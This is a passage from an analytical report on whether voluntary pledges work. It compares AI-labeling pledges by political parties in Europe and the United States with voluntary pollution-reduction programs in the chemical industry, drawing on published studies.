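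A later test by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants suggests that the label itself causes the penalty. According to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*, the foundation made two versions of an advertisement for an invented mayoral candidate, one with an AI-generated voice and facial expressions and one without any AI. Viewers recorded their reactions moment by moment. Their approval of the message fell sharply when a disclaimer appeared, even on the version made without AI. Disclaimers in large type reduced trust, and many viewers missed those in small type. The result agrees with Brennen's on the main question, but it is weaker evidence because the consultants' trade body has an interest in looser rules and the account gives no sample size.

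A labeling pledge therefore raises c for anyone who keeps it. A candidate can avoid the increase by giving up AI, which would be a real effect of the pledge, or by printing the label in type so small that hardly anyone reads it, which would technically keep the pledge. If the pledge covers every use of AI, a candidate who used it to tidy up a background may face the same penalty as one who faked a speech. Under a pledge that covers only deceptive uses, candidates would have to announce their own deceptions, which those willing to deceive voters are unlikely to do.

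Legislation changes a campaign's incentives because its rivals must also label their ads. By June 2026, more than 30 states had some law on AI in political ads, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). These laws don't guarantee that campaigns add the disclaimers, and there are signs of reluctance. When NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics asked the public for examples of AI in political ads, in *When it Comes to Understanding AI's Impact on Elections*, very few came from consultants. The researchers suspected that consultants did not want to admit to using AI because voters dislike it.

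### From individuals to campaigns and companies

Individuals feel guilt about breaking their word and pride in keeping it, but in an organization the person who signs a pledge is rarely the one who edits the video or sets the detection software's threshold. An employee hired after the signing is in roughly the same position as the deciders in Vanberg's experiment who were given a new partner. They knew that someone else had made that partner a promise, and they largely ignored it. The comparison isn't exact, because an employee works for the organization that made the promise and can lose a job for embarrassing it. But the threat of losing a job is an external sanction, and it depends on managers wanting the pledge kept.

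Organizations also give people unselfish reasons to lie. *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* found that an oath cut selfish lies among future managers by 70%, but had no significant effect on lies that benefited both the liar and the person deceived. Campaign staff who believe voters will be better off if their side wins may similarly think a misleading video benefits both them and the voters it deceives.

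The stakes and timing also differ. Zickfeld and colleagues' participants earned about 49 pence on average, so someone who reported no income saved about 17 pence in tax. They took their oath minutes before the temptation, and it worked slightly less well when the sorting task came in between. A campaign may sign a pledge in spring and face its strongest temptation in the last week of October, with an election at stake. But a candidate who signs in public can lose a reputation, unlike an anonymous laboratory player. The laboratory results could therefore understate the effect of a well-publicized pledge when rivals and reporters are watching.

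Precise wording and the fear of exposure probably carry over best to AI pledges, because neither depends on one person's conscience. A clear promise is easier for employees to follow and for journalists to check. The legislators who responded to Nyhan and Reifler's letters warning of exposure were working politicians in the middle of an election season.

None of these experimenters asked a random selection of campaigns to sign a pledge, which would be the most direct test. Researchers could choose half of the candidates in a large set of state races at random and invite them to sign a labeling pledge. They could also warn a random half of both the invited and uninvited candidates that someone will check their advertisements. They would then have to compare all the invited candidates, including those who refused to sign, with all the uninvited ones, because comparing only the signers would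 reintroduce selection bias. The trial would need thousands of candidates because detected breaches are rare. There are too few AI companies to run the same trial on them.

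## What voluntary programs in other industries achieved

AI pledges date only from 2023, so researchers cannot yet follow their signatories for a decade, as they can with companies that pledged to reduce pollution. More than a thousand American companies made such pledges in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The law already required larger factories to report their toxic releases every year, whether or not they had made a pledge, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has collected these reports in its Toxics Release Inventory since 1987. Researchers can therefore compare companies that joined a program with companies that did not.

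### Responsible Care

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The industry's US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, which it made a condition of membership. Members accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

The codes specified practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not say how much. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could have met it by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could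 expel members for ignoring the codes but had never done so.

King and Lenox studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then estimated how much a facility of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit that year. A facility's score was its actual emissions minus its expected emissions. Suppose a plant cut its emissions from 120 to 110 while the expected level fell from 100 to 85. Its score would worsen from 20 to 25 even though it polluted less, because it cut emissions by less than expected.

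The companies that joined were larger and better known than the rest, and dirtier than others in the same line of business. After 1990 they improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox adjusted for size, visibility and starting emissions, but members may have differed in unmeasured ways. For example, they may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. King and Lenox therefore also compared each firm with itself over time, which removes any difference between firms that stays constant. Members' slower improvement was then no longer statistically significant. But this comparison can detect an effect only through firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the program didn't help than that it did harm.

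Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period. Lenox attributed this progress mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Non-members began improving faster after 1990, but members did not. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn attention to non-members, in which case comparing them with members understates the program's benefit.

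Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with selection more directly by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. Suppose officials in New Jersey press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there. Joining Responsible Care now costs Dow less, because Dow already has to do some of the work the program requires. If Dow joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too, for a reason unrelated to Louisiana. Economists call the pressure in New Jersey an instrumental variable. The method assumes that this pressure affects pollution in Louisiana only through membership. If Dow also copied cleaner methods from New Jersey to Louisiana, the program would look more effective than it was.

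Even so, an early version of the study, covering 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, found that members' plants did not reduce their pollution per employee relative to comparable plants outside the program. Some versions of the analysis showed a relative increase of 7 to 9% in toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee. The final version, published in 2013 with more plants, estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. In the unadjusted figures, by contrast, air pollution per employee fell faster at members' plants (11.8% a year) than at others (2.6%). Members started out dirtier, and King and Lenox found that dirty plants tend to improve faster, which may explain part of that gap.

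The same program seems to have reduced accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, again used instrumental variables and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69.3% reduction. When they matched members' plants with similar plants outside the program, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Both estimates indicate a benefit, but its size is uncertain. The results for accidents and pollution probably differ because an explosion damages the company's own plant, while neighbors bear most of the harm from routine emissions. Political deepfakes are more like emissions, since voters bear most of the harm.

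### Adding outside auditors

In 2002 the trade association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, announced that independent auditors would certify every member. Certification began in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King wrote that a federal government report had credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the program.

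The improvement is hard to find in the data. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It compared the change in emissions at members' plants after certification with the change at other chemical plants over the same years, and used instrumental variables to account for companies' choice to join. Certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison of 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents either.

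These results are weaker evidence against auditing than they may seem. According to an earlier draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), the auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, not how much it emitted, so a heavy polluter with good paperwork could pass. The equivalent for AI would be an auditor who confirms that a platform has a deepfake policy and a team in charge of it, but never posts a test video to see whether the platform labels it. Government rules had also expanded to cover 75% of the original Responsible Care activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988, so there was less left for a voluntary audit to change.

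King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. Joseph Rees, who wrote a book about the institute, considered it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It twice gave the commission its assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know what a company is doing and have no stake in protecting it.

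### The 33/50 program

In February 1991, the EPA launched the voluntary 33/50 program, asking companies to help cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by the end of 1992 and by 50% by the end of 1995. Companies chose their own targets. About 1,300 joined, or 13% of those eligible, but they accounted for more than 60% of the releases in 1988.

The program succeeded if judged by adherence. Releases had halved by 1994, a year early. EPA (1999) reported in its final record of the program that 593 of the 779 companies whose pledges it could measure against 1988 levels met or exceeded their targets. Together, the 779 companies pledged cuts of 370 million pounds and achieved 507 million.

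The program may not have caused all of these reductions. Congress's audit agency, the GAO, calculated in *Toxic Substances* (1994) that about 40% of the reductions reported by 1992 had taken place before the program existed, and that companies outside the program had made 26% of the reductions. Because the EPA measured from 1988, a company that had already cut its releases by 1990 could sign in 1991 and count those cuts toward its pledge.

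The EPA's totals allow a rough version of the difference-in-differences calculation. Amounts are in millions of pounds and include waste that factories sent elsewhere for treatment or disposal. The last two columns show the average yearly decline, calculated from those totals.

| | 1988 | 1990 | 1995 | Yearly decline, 1988–90 | Yearly decline, 1990–95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 935 | 743 | 338 | 10.8% | 14.6% |
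| Non-participants | 562 | 522 | 335 | 3.6% | 8.5% |

Participants reduced their releases faster than non-participants while the program ran, but they had also done so before it began. What matters is how much each group sped up:

(14.6 − 10.8) − (8.5 − 3.6) = −1.1 points.

On this measure, participants sped up slightly less than nonparticipants. Two years is a short period for establishing a trend, so this small difference means little, but the figures do not show that signing made a difference. The EPA defended the program by saying it had also influenced companies that did not join, an effect this calculation would miss.

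Economists using more careful methods have also disagreed. *Voluntary Pollution Reductions* (Innes and Sam, 2008) summarizes the dispute. Khanna and Damon found in 1999 that the program led to significant reductions, while Vidovic and Khanna argued in 2007 that the effect disappears after adjusting for whatever happened to all companies in a given year, such as a new technology or a recession. Innes and Sam themselves consider the program effective.

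The Montreal Protocol, a treaty that protects the ozone layer, also caused some of the reductions. The largest were in chemicals that the United States was phasing out under the treaty. Releases of one of these, 1,1,1-trichloroethane, fell by 88% between 1988 and 1995. But releases of the program's other chemicals also fell by 50%, so the treaty was not the only cause. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, noted that the EPA's evaluation could not separate the program's effect from that of other activities.

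### ISO 14001

The most favorable evidence comes from ISO 14001, an environmental management standard published by the International Organization for Standardization. A company earns certification by passing an outside audit of its management system, but the standard sets no limit on emissions.

*Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied more than 3,000 US facilities that the Clean Air Act regulates as major polluters. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after adjusting for other differences between them. A companion study of about 3,700 facilities, *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, found that joining also improved compliance with government regulations. *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets* (Toffel, 2006) found that companies that sought the certificate were already cleaner than others, and that adopting the standard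 made them cleaner still. Toffel suspected that independent verification was what earlier programs had lacked.

That explanation fits poorly with the later history of Responsible Care, whose trade association modeled its audits on those of ISO 14001 but got no measurable improvement. One difference is that companies volunteer for ISO audits, so those that expect to fail can stay away, whereas Responsible Care's members had to accept audits or leave the association. Some of the apparent benefit of ISO 14001 may therefore come from companies that were already planning to improve and wanted a certificate to prove it. Statistical adjustments can only partly remove this selection effect, because researchers can observe a company's past emissions but not its plans.

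Other studies of the standard disagree. *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, an early version of a study by Nemati, Zheng and Hu, lists several that found no relationship between certification and environmental performance, including a 2008 meta-analysis by Darnall and Sides that pooled earlier research on voluntary programs. If cleaner companies join one program and dirtier companies join another, averaging the results does not remove the bias in either comparison. In their published study of factories that make vehicles and other transportation equipment, Nemati, Zheng and Hu (2019) used instrumental variables and concluded that encouraging certification might reduce toxic releases at large firms.

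### Who follows through

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) examined when companies that promise to police themselves go on to do it. They studied US industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 and argued that the legal environment affects whether companies follow through. Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law, which most needed to change, were significantly less likely to keep their promises. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can make use of a company's existing willingness to comply, but can't replace enforcement that deters violations.

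A signatory's record before signing can help a regulator or journalist judge whether it will keep its word. In the 33/50 program, similarly, companies that met their pledges had already cut their releases by 22% between 1988 and 1990, compared with 15% for those that went on to miss them. Over the next five years, releases from the companies that missed their pledges rose by about 1%.

### Why AI pledges are harder to judge

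King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, because few are as closely measured as American chemicals. AI has no equivalent of the Toxics Release Inventory, in which signatories and non-signatories report the same kind of harm in the same units. Creating one would help, but companies would need to count consistently. In 1989 the EPA changed its instructions for reporting ammonium sulfate, and that change alone lowered the nation's reported toxic releases by about 400 million pounds. A platform could similarly lower its count of deceptive content by narrowing the definition.

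AI products also change much faster than chemical plants. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger had 14 years of data, while the Munich accord's commitments lasted less than 11 months. Developers often replace a model within a year, so if a company labels more of its output after signing a pledge, the cause may be a new model it would have released anyway.

The small number of AI companies also makes it harder to tell whether pledges work. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries almost every firm tends to join a program at once, which leaves researchers no nonmembers to compare with the members. Environmental researchers have had many more cases to study. *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (Flankova, Tashman and colleagues, 2024) pooled 103 studies of 23 programs to examine whether stricter governance makes programs work better. But a small industry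 may find it easier to police itself. King and Lenox mention the small number of companies as one way nuclear power differed from chemicals.

The largest difference is who does the harm. A chemical company controls its own releases, but a deepfake usually needs a user who decides to make it, and often a platform that the toolmaker does not own. Two of Responsible Care's codes did ask members to audit their suppliers and customers and train them where necessary. But King and Lenox measured only releases from members' own plants, so their results provide little evidence about whether a pledge can change what customers do. Political parties are closer to chemical companies in that they control their own posts. Those posts are public, so researchers can count the deepfakes among them.

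## European parties that signed: what their campaign material shows

The European political parties signed a pledge before the European Parliament elections of June 2024, and six German parties signed another before the federal election of February 2025. Both pledges require a label on AI-generated content, so researchers can check a party's posts by determining whether AI made a picture and whether it has a label. They don't need to decide whether the picture misled anyone. Labels are easy to check, but AI images get harder to recognize as the tools improve.

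### The European code of conduct

The *Code of Conduct for the 2024 European Parliament Elections* (2024) lists ten European parties and seven national ones as signatories. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organization that supports democracy, drew it up with the European Commission and the parties. A European party is an alliance of national parties from different countries. The European People's Party, for example, includes Germany's CDU and France's Les Républicains. But in European elections, voters mostly choose between national parties, which also do most of the campaigning. The seven national signatories came from Finland, Sweden, Denmark, Ireland and Germany, and the German one was the small Free Voters party. No national party from France, Italy, Spain or Poland signed. The code therefore covered the alliances but very few of the parties that voters saw on their ballots.

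In clause 3.b, signatories promise not to use audio, images or video, made with or without AI, to deceptively alter or fake candidates, officials or anyone else involved in the election. The clause also says that AI-generated content "is only permitted when clearly labelled." It encourages watermarks and provenance data but does not require them. The Commission and the researchers who checked the parties' posts took the labelling rule to cover all AI content, so even an AI-generated picture of a tractor would need a label. That is the more natural reading, but a party could argue that the rule covers only deceptive material because it appears in a list of misleading content.

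This is much more precise than anything in the Munich accord. The signatories also promised to remove offending content without delay, to encourage their member parties to sign or observe the code, to cooperate with journalists and researchers who monitored it, and to hold a review after the election. But the code has no sanction and appoints nobody to rule on breaches. It leaves oversight to the media, researchers and voters, so in the compliance condition S was zero and p depended on volunteers.

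### Identity and Democracy

One of the ten signatories was Identity and Democracy (ID), an alliance of far-right parties that included France's Rassemblement National (RN) and Italy's Lega. It seems to have signed without much enthusiasm. ID did not take full part in the ceremony on April 9, 2024, and the Commission announced that day only that ID intended to sign. An ID official later told the German news agency dpa that it had signed.

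The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council think tank, found in *Far-right parties employed generative AI ahead of European Parliament elections* (2024) that ID had used images from the generators Midjourney and Stable Diffusion dozens of times. The images showed migrants "invading" Europe, tractors at farmers' protests and unflattering versions of EU politicians, and only one had a label.

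DFRLab's conclusion that nearly all of these posts violated the code is too strong, because its count starts in autumn 2023, about six months before ID signed. For example, a video advertisement containing nine AI images first appeared that October. DFRLab does not say how many of the posts came after April 9. It says ID's French website published three posters with AI images of migrants "despite" the signature, but these urged members of the European Parliament not to vote for the EU's migration pact. Parliament voted on the pact on April 10, so the posters may also predate the pledge.

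ID probably broke the code even if it posted its AI images before signing, because it had promised to remove offending content without delay. If that promise covers older posts, ID should have removed or labeled the images after signing, but in June DFRLab still found only one label. The pledge did little to get ID to label its images. It might have led ID to post fewer of them, which DFRLab could have tested by comparing the months before and after the signing.

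DFRLab looked at the far right and did not examine the other nine signatories in the same way, so its findings are good evidence about ID but can't establish how often signatories in general kept the code.

For the other parties, the main evidence is self-reported. The European Commission's *Report on the 2024 elections to the European Parliament* (2025) credits six European parties with good practices such as briefing their staff, turning the commitments into internal rules and reviewing the campaign afterwards. ID is not among them. The European Free Alliance reported that it had labeled its AI content, and the European Green Party reported that it had its own AI code. Most of the national parties that answered the Commission's survey gave no details about their use of AI. One Croatian party confirmed "full adherence" although no Croatian party had signed, and a Swedish party had decided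 not to follow the code. The Commission also acknowledged that some unmarked AI images had violated the commitments.

A party can hold staff briefings and reviews and still publish unlabeled AI-generated pictures. The European Free Alliance's claim is more useful because outsiders can check it against the party's posts.

### Lega's images fell outside the code

The most widely seen AI images of the campaign in Italy came from Lega, which had made no pledge. Nazari and De Sessa (2024), in *Salvini and Lega's electoral campaign uses non-watermarked AI images*, counted 19 posts with unlabeled, apparently AI-generated images between May 22 and June 9, 2024. Most were on the personal accounts of Matteo Salvini, Lega's leader and Italy's deputy prime minister, and a few were on Lega's own. Salvini also used one of the images in a Facebook advertisement that cost at most €5,000 and reached more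 than three million users. DFRLab describes a picture of bearded men burning Dante's *Divine Comedy*, which accompanied a claim that Muslim children had refused to study Dante. Another picture, of a pregnant man, got 612,000 views on X.

These posts would have broken clause 3.b if Lega had signed the code. But Nazari and De Sessa explain that the code applied only to European parties and to national members that had signed it themselves. DFRLab was therefore mistaken to write that Lega and RN might face consequences for violating it. ID had only promised to encourage its members to sign or observe the code, and any encouragement it gave Lega had no visible effect.

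An alliance can therefore take credit for a pledge while its members keep posting what the pledge forbids. The code could have avoided this by requiring each European party to bring in its national members, but fewer alliances might then have signed, as with the strict clubs Potoski and Prakash describe.

Lega continued to use AI images after the election. In April 2025, opposition parties complained to Italy's communications regulator about pictures that Salvini had shared, according to Arab News' *Italy's far-right League faces complaint over 'racist, Islamophobic' AI-generated images* (2025). The parties accused Lega of inciting hatred, which is a matter for a regulator whether or not a party has signed a pledge.

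### French parties in 2024

The nonprofit AI Forensics made a more systematic count in France. Its report *Artificial Elections* (Romano, Schueler et al., 2024) covers 38 parties and coalitions from May 1 to June 28, 2024, which includes the European elections and the campaign for the first round of the French legislative elections. The researchers checked each party's website and at most one account on each of six platforms, including 33 accounts on X, 32 on Facebook and 27 on Instagram.

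Three investigators independently judged whether each suspicious image came from AI. They then used two verification tools and a reverse image search, and counted a post only if all three checks confirmed their judgment. This rule limits false accusations but misses some AI images. It probably missed few labeled ones, though, because those would have been the easiest to recognize.

They found 51 posts, containing 25 different images:

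| Party | Posts with AI images | Labeled |
|---|---|---|
| Reconquête | 33 | 0 |
| Les Patriotes | 9 | 0 |
| Rassemblement National | 7 | 0 |
| L'Alliance Rurale | 1 | 0 |
| Union des Démocrates et Indépendants | 1 | 0 |
| The other 33 parties and coalitions | 0 | – |

The first three are far-right or nationalist parties, and most of their images attacked immigration or the EU. The platforms that carried the posts did not label them either. The figure for RN understates its use of AI because it covers only the party's official accounts. RN also ran a separate campaign called "L'Europe Sans Eux" ("Europe Without Them"), which had its own website and accounts and made AI images a central feature. The official accounts shared some of that material. The study also excluded candidates' personal accounts, where most of the Lega images appeared.

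None of the five parties had signed the code, though Romano and colleagues describe their unlabeled posts as negligence toward their commitments. RN belonged to an alliance that had signed, which gave it at most a moral obligation. Desmarais (2024), in *Far-right, including France's National Rally, use AI to support political messaging*, reported that AI Forensics planned to send its findings to the Commission, hoping for some repercussion for parties that had breached the codes. However, the code provided no penalty for the Commission to impose.

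The study is more useful for showing how parties behave without a pledge. No French party had promised to avoid or label AI images, yet the researchers found none in 33 of the 38 cases. AI use was much more closely associated with a party's political outlook than with whether its European alliance had signed. The Socialists and Les Républicains belonged to alliances that had signed, but so did RN.

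### Two local elections in 2026

AI Forensics repeated the study for the 2026 French municipal elections, covering January 14 to March 14. The resulting report, *Artificial Elections 2.0* (2026), found that parties still left most of their AI content unlabeled, but that using AI had become normal and was increasingly replacing human-made campaign material. Parties on the right and far right used AI most. The 2024 study had found no AI images on the accounts of Renaissance, President Macron's party, but in 2026 Renaissance was among the main users, along with Reconquête.

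Renaissance's restraint with AI images in 2024 was not prompted by a national pledge, and it did not last. A party may avoid such images because the tools are new, the results look crude or its designers prefer photographs, but these reasons weaken as the tools improve.

Some of the French images that parties left unlabeled contained a watermark, such as Google's SynthID, added by the maker of the AI tool. Such a watermark can't replace a party's promise to label, because most voters will never run a detector on a campaign post.

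Dutch parties also labeled few of their AI images. According to the University of Amsterdam's *New CampAIgn Tracker reveals 90% of AI election content has no label* (2026), researchers followed parties and candidates in 30 municipalities on four platforms before that year's local elections. In the first ten days of March, they flagged 192 posts with AI visuals, 90% of them without a label. The radical-right PVV produced the most, and its candidates posted 37 of the 46 AI items in Lelystad. The researchers mention no pledge, and they expected the EU's AI Act to make labeling compulsory that August. Since a tenth of the posts did have a label, some campaigns seem willing to label AI content before a law requires it, although the reason isn't clear from the figures.

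### Germany's fairness agreement

Germany offers a better test, because national parties signed the pledge themselves and researchers used the same method to count images from signatories and non-signatories. In December 2024, after the governing coalition collapsed, the SPD, CDU, CSU, Greens, FDP and the Left agreed on rules for the early election in February 2025. BSW, a new party that combines left-wing economic policies with opposition to immigration, refused to sign. The signatories excluded the far-right AfD and agreed not to cooperate with it.

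The text, published as the SPD's *Vereinbarung zu einem fairen Bundestagswahlkampf* ("Agreement on a Fair Federal Election Campaign"), contains two promises about synthetic media. The parties will label any AI-generated image, video or sound as "AI-generated content". The label must be unmistakable, impossible to overlook and inseparable from the content, so a note in the caption would not be enough. The parties will also not use deepfakes to make rivals appear to say things they did not say. A party that sees a breach is to raise it with the management of the party responsible so that they can clear it up. The signatories set up no review panel or penalties and did not promise to make complaints public.

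The pledge set out the exact words of the label, and specific promises did well in the honesty experiments. The signatories were also rivals with good reason to watch each other, and they had signed only weeks before the main part of the campaign.

*A new face of political advertising?* (Geise, Luther and colleagues, 2025) covers everything that the main parties and their youth organizations posted on Instagram in the six weeks before the vote, which came to 1,553 images on party accounts and 315 on youth accounts, including videos. Four trained coders looked for signs of AI such as unrealistic skin or fabric, six-fingered hands and objects floating in the air. They classified 68 images, just under 4%, as AI-generated. They then checked the image and the accompanying text for any disclosure, a more lenient test than the agreement's.

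| Accounts | Signed the agreement? | AI images | Labeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AfD | No, left out | 39 | 0 |
| BSW | No, refused | 3 | 0 |
| CSU | Yes | 8 | 0 |
| CDU, SPD, Greens, FDP and the Left together | Yes | 3 | 0 |
| Jusos (the SPD's youth organization) | Through its party, if at all | 13 | 0 |
| Linksjugend (the Left's youth organization) | Through its party, if at all | 2 | 0 |

Geise and colleagues' figures can be used to check compliance with the agreement, although they did not set out to test it. The signatory parties posted 11 AI images (the 53 on all party accounts, minus 39 from AfD and 3 from BSW). The agreement required a label on all 11, and none had one. It is less clear whether the agreement bound the youth organizations, because it mentions only parties. One of these organizations, the Jusos, used a picture to promise punctual public transport everywhere. It showed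 a girl with a distorted face next to a bench that changes from yellow plastic to brown wood.

### How far to trust the German count

The coders could recognize only AI images with telltale signs, so they would have missed those made with better tools or by more careful designers. The true number of AI images is probably higher, and part of the gap between AfD and the other parties could come from differences in how well the images were made.

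Geise and colleagues ran two commercial detectors on the images that the coders had flagged, but the two gave very different results. The median score was 0.77 from one and 0.02 from the other, where 1 means certainly AI. They decided to rely on the human coders, while accepting that they could not be completely sure about every image. Only 11 images came from signatory parties, so a few mistakes would change the comparison of AI use. Mistakes would matter less for labels, because the signatories would have had nothing to label only if the coders were wrong about all 11.

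The study also covers only party organizations' Instagram accounts, and it excludes real photographs altered with AI. Candidates may have behaved better or worse than their parties. A party could also have labeled its images on Facebook but not on Instagram, though it would have had no obvious reason to.

### Whether the agreement explains the gap

Neither the signatories nor the non-signatories labeled any of the AI images found. Even without a comparison group, it would be clear that the agreement didn't raise the share of signatories' AI images with a label, because that share was zero.

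The parties differed mainly in how much AI they used. Around half of the images AfD posted on Instagram were AI-generated, which implies about 80 AfD images in total and about 1,470 from the other parties. Of those 1,470, 14 (1%) were AI-generated. The agreement did not include a commitment to use less AI, but a party might have chosen ordinary photographs to avoid the loss of trust that labels caused in Brennen's experiment. The CSU, at least, does not seem to have reasoned this way, since it used AI images without labeling them.

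Selection explains the difference between AfD and the other parties much better than the agreement does. Well-behaved parties choosing to sign is only part of that selection, because the signatories also excluded AfD for its politics. Romano and colleagues mention that AfD had already used AI images in earlier campaigns, so the difference probably existed before the agreement.

France supports this explanation. In 2024, far-right parties in France used AI images heavily while most mainstream parties used none, and no French party had signed an agreement. The pattern in Germany was much the same, although Germany had an agreement. In EDMO's *How the European far right is using AI-generated content to engage voters*, Claes de Vreese, a professor of AI and society at the University of Amsterdam, suggests that far-right parties use AI because it quickly produces striking images that suit their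 messages. A party that warns of an invasion or a collapse can't easily photograph it, so it would lose more by giving up AI images than would a party that mainly shows its candidates meeting voters.

BSW is the only party in the German data that could have signed and chose not to. It posted three AI images, fewer than the CSU, which had signed. A single party is weak evidence, but if the agreement had reduced AI use, BSW would probably have used more AI than the signatories.

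A difference-in-differences test would also need counts from before the agreement, for example from the state elections of September 2024.

The broken labeling promise may also have harmed voters less than the figures suggest. Almost half of the 68 images were symbolic, such as illustrations of a policy, and only four were portraits of politicians. The images most likely to mislead were probably those of invented "ordinary citizens" who appeared to support a party, and these came mainly from AfD, which had made no pledge. The signatories also promised not to fabricate statements by rivals, which would harm voters more. They may well have kept that promise, but Geise and colleagues did not test it, and few parties would have wanted to be caught fabricating such statements anyway.

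### Checks that came too late

In both elections, most outside checks came too late to influence the campaign. Nazari and De Sessa published on June 6, 2024, the day voting began in the European elections, and DFRLab published two days after it ended. AI Forensics released its French study on July 4, between the two rounds of the legislative elections. The German analysis appeared in a journal's last issue of 2025, months after the vote. A campaign manager deciding in January whether to label a picture had little reason to worry about an article that would appear so late, so p was close to zero for the purpose of winning the election.

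Rival parties could have checked sooner, and the German agreement relied on them to do so. But they had to take complaints to each other's managers, so voters might never hear about a breach. The SPD would also have found it awkward to complain about the CSU's pictures while its own youth organization was posting more of them.

The Dutch researchers published their first results during the campaign and kept updating a public dashboard that showed which parties were posting AI images and whether they labeled them. Nyhan and Reifler's letters to American legislators suggest that politicians may take more care when they know someone is checking. Telling parties about a similar dashboard on the day they sign a labeling pledge would give them a reason to keep the pledge before the vote.

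## American campaigns: fairness codes, individual promises and the 2026 midterms

American parties entered the 2026 midterm elections without an agreement like Germany's fairness agreement, though voluntary codes are not new to American candidates. California election officials give every candidate who files to run a copy of the state's Code of Fair Campaign Practices. Signing is voluntary. Candidates who sign promise to avoid character defamation, whispering campaigns, appeals to prejudice, and dishonest practices that tend to undermine free elections. They also promise to immediately and publicly repudiate any supporter who uses such methods on their behalf. The signed forms are public records, but the code sets no penalty for breaking it.

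A candidate who signed this code and then posted a deepfake of a rival would arguably break it, even though the code is older than the technology. An AI pledge is more precise, because whether a video shows a rival saying words the rival never said is a question of fact, while campaigns can argue over whether an attack was dishonest.

The promise to repudiate supporters deals with a problem that most AI pledges ignore. Candidates do not control much of the advertising in American races. Of the 25 biggest spenders on congressional and governors' races in two weeks of May 2026, 16 were not candidates, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026). A candidate's own pledge does not bind these groups. Under California's code the candidate at least has to disown them, though the advertisement can stay on the air. (The People's Pledge, an agreement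 between Senate candidates in Massachusetts, went further and attached a cost to outside advertising.)

It is hard to tell from California alone whether such a code works. Every candidate receives the form, so there is no uninvited group for comparison, and candidates who sign may already have planned a clean campaign.

### Pledges that candidates did not take

The first AI pledges for American candidates came from outside the parties. In 2023 Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called on the two major parties and their presidential candidates to promise not to mislead voters with generative AI or deepfakes. It argued that the technology favors neither side, except whichever is more willing to deceive. If so, two parties that gave up deepfakes together would lose about equally. Public Citizen worried most about a fake released just before election day, when the victim would have no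 time to deny it. The group also asked the Federal Election Commission to ban deceptive AI in campaign advertisements.

Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, asked the 2024 presidential candidates to take a more detailed pledge. Candidates who took it would label anything they made with generative AI, and would not use AI to misrepresent their own or a competitor's words or actions, or to confuse people about how to vote. No candidate had taken the pledge when Nover wrote about it in *I pledge allegiance against AI*.

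Some of the people Fowler was addressing would have had to change their behavior. In April 2023 the Republican National Committee had run an AI-generated advertisement depicting a dystopian second term for President Biden, and in July Ron DeSantis had used an artificial version of Donald Trump's voice in an attack on Trump. Both would have needed a label under Fowler's first promise. But a candidate with no plans to use AI could have signed and changed almost nothing, and the selection account predicts that such candidates would sign. If none of them did, a signature was probably worth very little to them. Few voters would have recognized a columnist's pledge, and signing it would have given reporters a standard to hold the candidate to for the rest of the campaign.

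Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, liked the idea but thought that candidates who refused to sign would "drive us to a lower common denominator" unless the government set rules.

In May 2023, the board of the American Association of Political Consultants condemned deceptive generative AI and declared that using it would violate the association's code of ethics. Consultants are a sensible group to ask because they make many of the advertisements, and one firm may work for dozens of candidates. A trade association can also discipline its members, while a columnist cannot discipline a candidate. However, a campaign can hire a consultant who does not belong to the association, or make the video itself. As with the clubs that Potoski and Prakash describe, expulsion hurts a member only if clients care about membership.

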